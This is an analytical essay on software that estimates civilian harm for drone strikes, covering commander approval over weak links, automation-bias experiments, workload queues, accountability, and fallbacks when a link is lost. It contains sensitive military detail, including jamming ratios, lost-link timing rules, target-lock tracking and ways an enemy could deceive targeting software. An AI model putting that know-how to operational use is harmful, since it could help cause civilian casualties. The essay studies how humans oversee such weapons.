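Suppose the aircraft circles the farmhouse for ten minutes and sees no sign of life. If a family at home would show some sign 40% of the time, the chance that they are there falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

The expected harm falls only from 0.4 to 0.3. Software that treated a place as empty because nobody was seen there would report zero. The 40% is a guess about how often people in this region step outside, and families near the front may deliberately stay out of sight.

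A US air strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how badly such an assumption can fail. Defense Daily reports that the bomb, aimed at two snipers on the second floor of a building, also set off explosives planted by the Islamic State group and killed more than 100 civilians. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be there. The planners made no informal estimate just before the strike, partly because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops. The investigating general found that the officer who approved the strike didn't know about the civilians and would have refused if he had known. The researcher John Emery argues that the harm was foreseeable, because the planners had assumed away a risk that their own earlier assessment and the nature of urban warfare should have made clear.

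Population tables for houses are a poor guide to how many people are in a building where a neighbourhood has taken shelter. A 2% chance that 100 people are in a cellar, each with a 50% chance of being harmed, adds one casualty to the expected total. That is more than twice the figure for the farmhouse, although the cellar would be empty 98 times out of 100.

The US methodology does not account for unknown "transient" civilians, such as those in passing cars or walking down the street, unless planners can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is crossing the farmyard, where they would have a 90% chance of being harmed. A car with two people also passes every ten minutes and spends ten seconds in the hazard area, where each of them would have a 50% chance of being harmed. The yard adds 0.09 expected casualties and the road about 0.02, raising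 the total from 0.4 to 0.51.

An aircraft on the scene has an advantage over an analyst with a satellite photograph because it can see a car coming and wait. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) recommends software that watches for people entering the target area while the crew concentrates on the target. It also suggests comparing new images with those used for the estimate, to catch details such as an extra car outside a building. The proposals draw on several thousand incidents of civilian harm analysed by CNA, the US research organisation that employs Lewis and Ilachinski. Both functions would suit the aircraft because they can run on board when the link is down.

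### Wrong targets and deception

The US procedure assumes that someone has identified the target correctly before the estimate begins. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report in a footnote that misidentified targets cause most collateral damage incidents. Even an accurate estimate of the blast therefore leaves out the most common cause of harm. Lewis and Ilachinski similarly note that precision-guided weapons do not protect civilians whom an attacker has mistaken for a military target.

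The model can include this risk if the software accurately reports how uncertain it is about the target. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the "air-defence vehicle" is a lorry with two farm workers in it, each of whom would have a 90% chance of being harmed. That adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.18 casualties to the estimate. In the earlier example, only 31% of the aircraft's requests concerned a real target, so the chance of error would be 69% and the addition would be 1.24 casualties, three times the expected harm to the family in the farmhouse.

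The aircraft can also identify a vehicle correctly and then lose it. If the vehicle disappears under trees and a lorry comes out on the other side, the software may track the lorry as if it were the target. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend software that recognises such a swap and alerts the operator. The alert would be especially useful in a short-message exchange, where the commander cannot follow the vehicle herself.

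An enemy may also deceive the aircraft. Soldiers could hang out washing at an empty house to protect the vehicle beside it, or put a dummy vehicle next to an occupied house in the hope that an attack will kill civilians. They could paint a red cross on the barn. Lewis and Ilachinski want software to recognise such symbols and report them, but they acknowledge that an unscrupulous party may use them to deter attacks. Human analysts can fall for the same tricks, but if many aircraft use the same software, an enemy who finds a trick that works can probably repeat it until somebody notices.

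### Choosing what counts as harm

The software also needs a definition of harm, which cannot be derived from physics. The 10% limit used to draw the hazard area is a choice. If 20 people at a market just outside that area each had a 9% chance of a serious wound, the expected number of seriously wounded people would be 1.8, yet the estimate could still be "low". The limit also assumes a standing person in a summer-weight uniform, which is a poor model of a child.

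The level 5 total adds human shields who are there unwillingly or unknowingly, or whose status is unclear, but voluntary shields are not mentioned. It counts casualties without separating deaths from injuries, and it leaves out the value of a burnt harvest, although proportionality also covers damage to civilian property.

Indirect harm is the hardest case of this problem. Zając considers an attack on a bridge that also damages a nearby power plant. Some civilians die during the power cut because, for example, they can't charge their phones to call an ambulance. He insists that planners should include these deaths, although some legal scholars disagree. The US methodology covers some indirect harm, since specialist agencies add estimates for toxic clouds and floods, but its casualty worksheet has no line for deaths caused by a power cut.

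Such harm can easily exceed the harm visible on camera. For example, the missile might destroy a transformer near the farmhouse and cut power to 2,000 people, none of whom are anywhere near the strike. If the power cut raises each person's risk of dying by one in 10,000, it causes 0.2 expected deaths.

Zając proposes giving the weapon a database of essential infrastructure and restricting attacks in or near those sites. He argues that such sites hardly ever move, and that the enemy should announce it if, say, a hospital relocates. This would work well for power plants and dams, but less well for a village transformer that nobody has mapped or a generator that began supplying a clinic last week. The announcement would also have to reach the aircraft through the jamming.

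Zając could reply that people can settle all these definitions in advance and have the machine apply them. That would preserve his division of labour, but his "physics" would then include other people's decisions about whom to count. The commander needs to know what they decided, or she may assume that an estimate of zero includes harm from the power cut.

### Evidence on accuracy

Estimates are well calibrated if the predicted harm occurs about as often as predicted. For example, about 30% of attacks with a predicted 30% chance of casualties should cause some. A 2018 study co-written by Larry Lewis of CNA found that the formal US process had "never been calibrated with real world data," according to Defense Daily. In 2010, a study for the Joint Staff had already recommended checking the predictions against such data.

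Defense Daily reports that the Department of Defense calls its process rigorous and says it routinely updates the methodology with analysis of weapons and strikes. The 2015 instruction lists combat observations, weapons tests and computer models among its sources. But better data on blast and fragments can improve *p* without correcting errors in *n*. Lewis told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings systematically caused civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes.

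The estimates may be too high or too low. The US methodology rounds its figures up and uses maximum population densities, which tends to exaggerate the harm to the people it counts, but it treats harm to anyone it leaves out as zero. The 2018 study noted that calibration might show that the process overestimates harm in some cases, so commanders could attack without unfounded concern for civilians.

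There is even less public evidence on the software. When Defense Daily wrote about DCiDE in early 2021, the department had released nothing on whether it helped reduce civilian casualties. Asked how effective it was, Lewis said "we don't really have an answer". Lewis and Ilachinski examined a past strike in Afghanistan and concluded that some of the AI tools they propose might have prevented the harm. They call their work a first step, and they see no sign that armed forces are acquiring equipment because it protects civilians. There seems to be no public evaluation from 2025 or 2026 that compares automated estimates with actual casualties.

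Such an evaluation would need a lot of data. If software predicts a 30% chance of casualties in each of 100 attacks, casualties in anywhere from about 21 to 39 of them would be consistent with the prediction. Commanders also tend to refuse the attacks with the highest estimates, so nobody finds out whether those estimates were right.

The actual harm is often uncertain too, since an aircraft can't count the people under a collapsed roof. In its official report on civilian casualties in 2025, the US Department of War (2026), also called the Department of Defense, counts only incidents that probably caused at least one casualty. Ten incidents with a 40% chance of one casualty each would add nothing to the official total, although the expected number is four. Definitions can matter even more. Henry cites one estimate that civilians made up 2.5% of the victims of US drone strikes in 2011 and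 another that they made up 35%, and he attributes the gap mainly to disagreement over who counts as a combatant. Software calibrated to one of these figures would seem badly wrong if judged by the other.

The US has recently lost some of its means of collecting better records of civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by the end of September 2025 the department had not fully carried out any of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan to reduce such harm. The Army had stopped funding a data platform meant to standardise and store reports of civilian harm, and many of the specialist staff had left or moved to other work. The evaluation did not cover the accuracy of collateral damage estimates, but nobody can measure that accuracy without consistent records.

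The plan also called for standard terms for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General doubted that the Joint Staff had done what the plan intended, but the Joint Staff disputed this. If "probable" means 60% to the people who wrote the software and 90% to a commander who has to act on a short message, she may misjudge the risk to the family even when the estimate is correct.

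## The commander's decision on the machine's estimate

The commander learns from the aircraft's request that an attack on the vehicle beside the farmhouse would cause an expected 0.4 civilian casualties. She still has to work out what destroying the vehicle would gain, and whether an expected 0.4 casualties would be excessive for that gain.

The gain depends on plans that the aircraft has no data on. Destroying the vehicle is worth much more if friendly aircraft will cross the sector tonight, because it could shoot one down, than if their route now avoids the sector. Zając argues that the commander's assessment of the gain has to be one that a reasonable commander could make, because someone who overrates a useless position or an outdated weapon may order a disproportionate attack.

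No formula gives the number of casualties that is acceptable for destroying an air-defence vehicle. Zając discusses a proposal by J. D. Wright to grade both the harm and the advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. Substantial harm for a marginal advantage is clearly excessive. When the grades match, Wright considers the attack proportionate but advises against it in a counterinsurgency. Zając objects that this only moves the vagueness from the word "excessive" to the three grades. One officer might call an estimate of 0.4 casualties marginal, while another, thinking of a family of four, might call it moderate.

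Close cases therefore depend on what the commander should do when she is in doubt. Zając reads the law as allowing an attack unless the harm is clearly excessive. He also discusses Adil Haque's stricter ethical standard, which requires soldiers to hold back unless the attack is clearly proportionate. A weak link leaves the commander with more doubt, so the two standards will lead to different decisions more often.

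### Can one agent estimate the harm and another judge it?

Senior commanders already have to rely on estimates from expert analysts or specialised software, and Zając sees no reason why a valid judgment couldn't rest on a reliable estimate made by another person or a program. He adds in a footnote that anyone who denies this would also have to deny that lawyers and ethicists can judge whether the harm in a real or hypothetical case is excessive, since few of them could calculate the harm themselves.

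Writers who want humans to make the legal decisions accept some help of this kind. A paper from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, HCSS (2025), cites Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl, who argue that software can provide valuable input to decisions the law requires but should never replace human judgment.

The footnote proves less than it seems to. In a hypothetical case, the writer stipulates that two civilians will die, so the reader doesn't have to wonder whether the true number is ten. Zając himself says that such thought experiments assume a certainty that is rare in combat. People can evidently weigh harm described to them, but the commander also has to decide how far to believe the description.

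At headquarters, a commander can test an estimate by questioning the analyst who made it. She can ask why he thinks there are four people in the house and when anyone last looked at it. A good analyst may revise the estimate in reply, and a commander who has worked with him for months can tell when he is unsure. The aircraft sends her 300 bytes, and a picture would take more than a minute and a half to arrive on the slowest link.

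The argument still stands, but it now depends on knowing how often the estimate is wrong. A doctor rarely questions the laboratory that tests a patient's blood, but she can act on the result because other people have measured the test's error rate. Trials could measure the error rate of the aircraft's software, provided they included farmhouses, bad weather and people who hide. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which is the level of trust people can have in its performance. The commander has direct control over the attack but only indirect control over the estimate, and there are no published error rates from which she could judge how much to trust it.

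The two parts of the judgment also depend on each other. If the vehicle is a burnt-out wreck, destroying it gains almost nothing, and only the aircraft can notice this. If there is a 31% chance that the object is an air-defence vehicle, as in the earlier example, the expected gain is less than a third of what the commander planned for. Software can include the risk of a mistaken target in its estimate of the harm, but she has to allow for the smaller gain herself.

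The expected harm also depends on how the attack is carried out, because the aircraft could wait or fire from another direction. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that attackers must exhaust the duties of constant care and precaution before and during a proportionality assessment. If the request mentions only an immediate attack, the commander may judge that attack correctly without learning that a safer one was available.

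One clear benefit of separating the two jobs is that the commander can't adjust the harm estimate to justify a strike she wants. Zając cites research suggesting that commanders overrate the gain from their preferred moves and value their own troops' lives above those of enemy civilians. He also imagines a pilot who wants a strike to go ahead and adjusts the estimate, perhaps unconsciously, until it falls below the permitted level. Software wouldn't adjust the estimate for that reason, though Zając doesn't claim that it is free of other biases. The commander could still exaggerate the gain, but headquarters could make this harder by having her record what the vehicle is worth before she sees the estimate.

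### Four messages about the same farmhouse

Suppose the commander would accept up to 0.5 expected casualties to destroy this vehicle. Real judgments are less exact, but a number makes it easier to see how each message could change her decision.

If the aircraft sends only "0.4", she approves. The number is below her limit, and it gives her nothing to ask about.

If the aircraft sends a range of "low 0, middle 0.4, high 4", the commander learns that an attack could harm four people, but not how likely that is. She would learn more from a description in words, such as "there is an even chance that a family of four is at home, and if they are, a one-in-five chance that the house collapses on them". The aircraft can transmit this as a few short codes, which a computer at headquarters turns into a sentence. She would then know that there is a one-in-ten chance of harming the whole family, and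 she might refuse that risk even though the average is below her limit.

Unlike the bare number, the sentence also contains an assumption that she can correct. If she knows that the army evacuated the village last week, she may lower the estimated chance that the family is at home from 50% to 5%, which reduces the expected harm to 0.04.

If the aircraft adds an image, the commander may notice something that the software doesn't use, such as smoke from the chimney. Suppose it is a cold day, and smoke would be visible 60% of the time with the family at home and 5% of the time without them. If she sees smoke, the chance that they are there rises to

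(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 92%

and the expected harm rises to 0.74, so she refuses. If she sees none, the chance falls to about 30% and the expected harm to 0.24, so she approves. She would see smoke in about a third of such cases. By refusing those attacks, she would reduce the average harm across all the requests from 0.4 to 0.16. The image is therefore very valuable here, because it can change her decision. It would be worth much less if she were willing to accept a whole casualty, since she would then approve with or without smoke.

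The aircraft could also offer her a choice.

| Option | Expected civilian casualties | Chance that the vehicle escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 0.4 | Almost none |
| Wait up to 20 minutes for it to drive clear | 0.04 | 30% |

Waiting prevents 0.36 expected casualties. Suppose the vehicle, if it escapes, has a 10% chance of later shooting down a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. Waiting then adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.06 expected deaths among the crew. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, holds that a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. By that standard she should wait, unless destroying the vehicle has further military value that outweighs the difference.

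Now suppose a transport carrying 20 people will pass within range in ten minutes, and the vehicle has an even chance of shooting it down. Waiting would then mean ten expected deaths, and the commander should attack at once. The aircraft would send her the same table in both situations. She may be the only one who knows about the transport, which is the strongest reason to involve her.

### Experiments on people who take a machine's advice

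The calculations assume that the commander uses each new fact correctly. But people may defer to a machine too readily (automation bias) or reject its advice even when it is good (algorithm aversion).

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random.

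When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 people, and in 67% in the second, with 423 people online. In the first experiment, 72% of the initial answers were right, but only 54% of the final answers after a disagreement were. In the second, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer and felt about 16 percentage points more confident, although the robot's agreement was as random as its disagreement.

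In one version of the second experiment, which resembled a short message, the robot showed no reaction to people's choices and displayed its verdict only in a text box. Participants still changed their answer in 65% of disagreements, compared with 68% for a talking robot with a humanlike face and gestures, so plain text evidently does not protect against overtrust.

The experiments are weaker evidence about competence than the accuracy figures suggest. Participants received no feedback on who had been right, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing an uncertain answer is sensible for someone who believes that. The mistake was to assume that an untested machine was competent. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not model real military procedures. But their participants had seen the images themselves, and those who felt surer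 of what they had seen were less likely to change their answers. The commander has no first impression of the farmhouse to compare with the machine's report.

Soldiers may behave differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

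In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, a cadet had about an 8% chance of following it and a member of the public about 18%. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, but it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The public hardly reacted to either description.

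Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets had also done better in the practice rounds. After years of routine, officers might be less careful than cadets. The researchers cite a review that found people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A commander who has received 50 good requests in a row may hardly read the next one.

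Both groups also appeared to reject the AI's correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this is weak evidence that people distrust the machine. The number of trials counted is close to the number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

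Better evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the collateral damage was high. In a separate essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information removed this gap and that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. He also warns against relying too much on a single study.

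The Israeli results are consistent with those of Holbrook and colleagues, because the experiments measured different things. Soldiers may trust a machine less than they trust an officer and still trust it more than the evidence warrants. The Israeli experiment compared soldiers' willingness to approve strikes, which doesn't show whether the approvals were right. An explanation is useful if it helps the commander tell a good request from a bad one, so one that makes soldiers approve more strikes isn't clearly an improvement.

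Distrust of a correct estimate can also kill civilians. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A commander who is sure the village is empty could likewise reject a correct report that a family is at home.

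In earlier design work on the Tomahawk missile, Cummings and Guerlain analysed the controller's tasks to find out which ones a computer should take over. When they tested a simple decision aid, they found a potential for automation bias. They considered it equally important that the analysis had shown where not to automate.

### Will approval become a formality?

Critics fear that the commander will approve whatever the machine proposes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians may decline as states accept probabilities in place of a legal assessment. A US delegation acknowledged a similar danger in a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, which said that an operator who reflexively pressed a button to approve recommended strikes would exercise "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

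The best-known example is Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, but accounts of its use are disputed. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the Israeli experiments, quotes the study, which mentions reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If they are right, the important decision was the choice of a confidence level, and careful operators could have done little to correct it afterwards.

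*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes how AI can determine which options reach a commander before she weighs any of them. In Talbert's example, the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when the software highlights a single building. She can still refuse, but her attention is already on that building. The same could happen over the farmhouse, since somebody decides which matches the aircraft should report.

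A fair comparison should include the mistakes people make without such software. The crew that watched the car in Kabul had live video and still misread it, and Holbrook and colleagues attribute many civilian deaths in US drone attacks at least partly to human cognitive biases. A short message could prevent some of these mistakes if it included a warning, absent from a video feed, that the camera never covered one side of the house.

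Being far from the fighting may also help her. Zając describes a US captain in Afghanistan who was under fire with two wounded men. After trying other ways to drive out the occupants of a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and her child were inside, and killed them. The commander at headquarters is in no such danger, and her aircraft has no crew to save. But she could still feel vengeful at a distance, and according to another reader's comment on Schneier's post, which summarises the Israeli study, more vengeful participants were more likely to approve strikes. Distance can also make it easier to think of the family as a decimal fraction in the machine's estimate.

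How much the commander thinks about a request depends partly on the effort and professional risk of refusing it. If "yes" takes one click and "no" requires a written explanation, she will say yes more often. The same may happen if her superiors count the targets she lets go but not the civilians she spares. A better system would require the same effort for every answer and preselect none. Asking for more information should be just as easy, and her superiors should not treat it as hesitation. Waiting for that information uses the aircraft's fuel and may give the vehicle time to leave, but these are military disadvantages she can weigh rather than penalties for doing her job.

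Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, define meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output. They think passive monitoring is insufficient and propose mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds. For the farmhouse, headquarters could require a second officer to read any request whose high figure exceeds two casualties. They add that friction once forced people to pause, and that AI removes much of it. A slow link restores some of that friction, but the delay helps only if the commander uses it to think.

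Training also reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained airline pilots. The paper recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand the system.

A commander may approve nearly every request because the requests are good or because she has stopped thinking about them. Headquarters could find out which by mixing in false requests with a deliberate flaw, such as an estimate of zero for a house with people in the yard. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into luggage scans. The false requests would come from a computer at headquarters, so approving one wouldn't launch anything. If she approves flawed requests as often as sound ones, her approval doesn't protect anyone.

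### One commander and many requests

Short messages allow one commander to serve many aircraft, but she can only think about one farmhouse at a time. Suppose each aircraft sends six requests an hour, at random moments, and she needs 30 seconds for each on average, sometimes more and sometimes less. In a standard model of queues, the average time from a request's arrival to her answer is

1 / (m − a) minutes

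where *m* is the number of requests she can answer in a minute, here two, and *a* is the number that arrive.

| Aircraft | Share of her time spent on requests | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 40 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 15 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The delay rises slowly at first and then very steeply as aircraft are added. With 18 aircraft, many of the commander's approvals would be based on pictures so old that the aircraft should reject the approvals. If she took a full minute over each decision, ten aircraft would overwhelm her. The obvious way to keep up is to spend less time on each request, so a heavy workload can turn approval into a formality even if she is conscientious. In Southern's simulation, accuracy on text messages was also much lower when prompts came every 30 seconds.

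Better software would reduce the commander's load. When only 31% of requests concern a real target, she spends over two-thirds of her time on lorries. A stricter threshold would remove many of these false requests, but the aircraft would also miss more real vehicles. Software could also put the most urgent request first, on a display similar to the Tomahawk missile control screen that Cummings describes. That screen has a time bar showing each missile's remaining fuel and time of impact, alongside the tools for retargeting and communication. The display should allow more time for a vehicle beside a house, which needs much more thought than one in an empty field.

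Several officers could also share the requests, but all of them need to know the plan. If one knows that a transport is due and another doesn't, they may give opposite answers about identical vehicles.

Armies have a strong incentive to use fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps to find targets, with only 20 people and performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Speed and staffing figures do not show whether the 20 people examined the risk to civilians as carefully as the larger cell did.

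The total harm could rise even if the commander judged every request well. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or attack every target. He contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. If the commander approved 50 attacks a day, each with an expected 0.4 civilian casualties, the expected total would be 20 a day, even though each attack might be proportionate by itself. She can't see this total in any single request, so headquarters should show it to her. Shereshevsky calls his argument theoretical and leaves open whether armies without such systems would cause much less destruction.

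### Who answers for a wrong estimate?

Suppose the commander approves the attack, and the missile kills ten people who were sheltering in the farmhouse cellar. Zając cites the legal scholar Homayounnejad's view that the decision is still judged by what the commander could expect beforehand, even if the information later proves flawed or incomplete. If she had good reason to rely on the estimate of 0.4, she did not break the rule, even though the result is terrible.

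Whether she had good reason depends on what she knew and could have found out. Her position is strong if the software had done well in tests on similar villages and the message gave no cause for doubt. It is much weaker if, according to the message, the camera had not covered the side with the cellar door, and she had time to ask for a picture. It is weaker still if the software had missed people in cellars twice that month and she had read the reports.

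If the commander is not to blame, someone else may be. A technician may have loaded an old map, the testers may have tried the software only on empty buildings, or a general may have sent the software to a region where nobody had tested it. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions in the organisation, not with the individual operator. Cummings (2006) warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that systems that help people make decisions are especially prone to ethical problems involving accountability.

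Responsibility can also be divided among so many people that nobody carries much of it. Each person may have made a small, excusable error, even though the errors together caused ten deaths. One remedy would be for a named officer to certify the software for a particular region, season and type of target, and to withdraw the certificate when the software's error rate exceeds a stated limit. That officer would take the place of the analyst whom the commander can't question.

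Errors in AI-assisted targeting can be hard to trace. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, cites an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. The investigation identified him as the first publicly known victim of an air strike for which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. That acknowledgement alone does not establish whether the software, the data or a person caused the fatal mistake.

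To find that out, investigators need records. Annett and Giordano call for decision logs that others can audit. Headquarters can easily store each request, the commander's answer, how long she took and the value she had given the target. But over a weak link, it receives only the summary. The full video, which might show a child going down the cellar steps, stays on the aircraft. If the aircraft is a one-way attack drone, the video is lost in the explosion, since the link is too slow to send it beforehand.

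## What the weapon does when no decision arrives

The aircraft over the farmhouse has sent its request and received no reply. It may have a lost link, meaning it can no longer exchange data with its operator, or the commander may still be deciding. The aircraft can't distinguish between the two, so its next step depends on what people decided beforehand.

| Fallback | What a human decided | When | Main danger |
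|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | That silence means no | Before take-off | The target escapes, and the enemy learns that jamming works |
| Finish the attack (target lock) | To attack this particular object | Usually seconds before the link failed | Nobody can call the attack off |
| Act within a collateral limit | How much expected civilian harm to accept for a named target or a type of target | Hours or days earlier | The decision no longer fits the situation |

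The aircraft also needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost. Headquarters can send a short signal every ten seconds, which the aircraft can receive without giving away its position. Gaps are normal if only 30% get through, but the chance that 13 in a row fail is 0.7¹³, or about 1%. The aircraft should therefore wait a little over two minutes before treating the link as lost. With a shorter wait, it would abandon good missions. If its fallback permits an attack, a shorter wait would also take decisions away from a commander who could still have made them.

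### Holding fire

The most cautious order is to treat silence as a refusal and not attack. A commander gives this order before take-off, or a designer builds it in, without having to foresee anything about the target. The aircraft can then wait, fly home or end its mission.

While the weapon waits, it can try to restore the link. In an earlier example, a powerful jammer 5 km from the aircraft was 8,000 times as strong as the commander's signal, too much even for the 1 kbit/s link. If the aircraft flies 5 km towards headquarters, which takes two minutes at 150 km/h, the ratio drops to about 3,700 and the slow link works again. A good zoom camera may still show the vehicle from there, though probably not a child behind the house.

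To fly home, the aircraft must keep fuel in reserve and find its way without GPS if the enemy jams that too. If its route and timetable are fixed, headquarters knows where a silent aircraft should be, and friendly gunners know not to shoot at it. But an enemy who has seen several aircraft use the same route can wait beside it.

A one-way drone can't land safely, so it needs another way to end its mission. The Latvian company Origin Robotics makes an interceptor drone, Blaze, that locks on to its target by itself while a human confirms the attack. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency that summarised a Business Insider report of August 2026, Blaze destroys itself if its link breaks. That works well for an interceptor, which attacks other drones in the air. But a drone carrying a large charge over a village has to come down somewhere, and unless someone has picked an empty field beforehand,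 holding fire could kill the people it was meant to protect.

The military drawback of holding fire whenever the aircraft is cut off is that targets escape, which gives the enemy a strong reason to jam. Suppose that over a working link the commander would approve 60 of every 100 requests to strike a vehicle. A jammer that cuts the link saves all 60 vehicles. The enemy also gains by parking beside houses, because that is where the aircraft most needs the commander's answer. The attacker can locate the jammer and strike it, but a jammer that reliably protects every vehicle around it is probably worth that risk.

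A collateral limit weakens this incentive. Under it, the aircraft might attack 35 of the 100 vehicles on its own, including 5 that the commander would have refused. Jamming then saves only 30 of the 60, but it also prevents the commander from stopping those five attacks. The attacker's position improves, but civilians near the vehicles bear the harm.

### Target lock

With target lock, the operator chooses a target by marking an object in the video just before the link fails. Software on the drone stores what the object looks like, searches each new frame for the best match near where the object should be, and steers towards it. The software doesn't need the radio, so the drone carries on if jamming cuts off the video or the commands.

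In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) call this kind of function "last mile targeting" and treat it separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. They argue that criticism of one kind of military AI doesn't always apply to another. In this case, the objection that a machine can't tell a soldier from a farmer is weaker because the drone's operator chose the target, but the objection that nobody can stop the drone still applies in full.

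The tracking software can also lose its target. A camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view shows a seven-metre vehicle as about 8 pixels long from 500 metres away, and 78 pixels long from 50 metres. Early in the approach, the software has so little detail to track that it may switch to a tractor of a similar shape. An operator who still has video can correct this.

Ukrainian forces now use target lock on many drones. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, called it very useful because Russian jamming often cuts the signal before a drone hits. A steep dive can also cut the signal to the Hornet, a medium-range strike drone that communicates through a Starlink terminal, because the antenna can lose the satellite. Target lock then guides the drone through the rest of the dive.

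UNIAN describes other versions of target lock, including the TFL-1, a module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells for several types of drone. On the LITAVR drone, the operator controls only the speed in the final phase, according to Ukraine's defence ministry. Bohdan Sas, who co-founded the drone maker Buntar Aerospace, considers target lock relatively easy to automate, partly because developers can start from a free software library. These accounts show that target lock is common, but none gives a hit rate.

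Zhluktenko also said that all the systems now on the battlefield "largely" keep a human in the loop. According to *Potrjeno* (2026), an article from the Slovenian news site Siol.net, Ukrainian officials go further and say that their rules forbid AI in the final stage of an attack. Soldiers and manufacturers therefore have good reason to stress the operator's role. But Iryna Terekh of Fire Point told UNN that her company uses both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade told 24 Канал in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones can pick out a particular target from a stored set, lock on to it and attack, with or without a pilot. Most Ukrainian operators probably choose their targets, but some of their drones could evidently do so without them.

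Accounts of the Spiderweb raid on Russian airfields, in which Ukraine claims its drones hit 41 aircraft, leave the same question open. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports Ukraine's claim that AI kept some drones flying towards their targets after they lost contact. UNIAN's more detailed version says that these drones followed a route people had planned, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. Just Security reported that operators picked the final target groups on their screens.

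If an operator had already marked a bomber, the drone was using target lock. If the drone flew a planned route and its warhead reacted to whatever looked like a bomber, people had chosen the airfield and the type of target, and software chose the aircraft. The difference hardly matters to civilians when the target is an airbase full of bombers, but it would matter a great deal in a farmyard. All these accounts are based on Ukrainian statements, which do not give how many drones lost their signal.

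### When nobody can call the attack off

A pilot with a working link could turn a first-person-view drone away as late as about 50 metres from the vehicle, less than two seconds before impact. If the link fails at 500 metres and the lock takes over, the last chance to stop the attack comes 18 seconds before impact. In that time, a child could run the 40 metres from the farmhouse to the vehicle.

When the link drops, the operator also loses the drone's clearest pictures of the target, which come as it gets close. The vehicle appears ten times as long on the screen from 50 metres as from 500 metres, and a pilot may only then notice that it is a burnt-out wreck or that somebody is sitting beside it.

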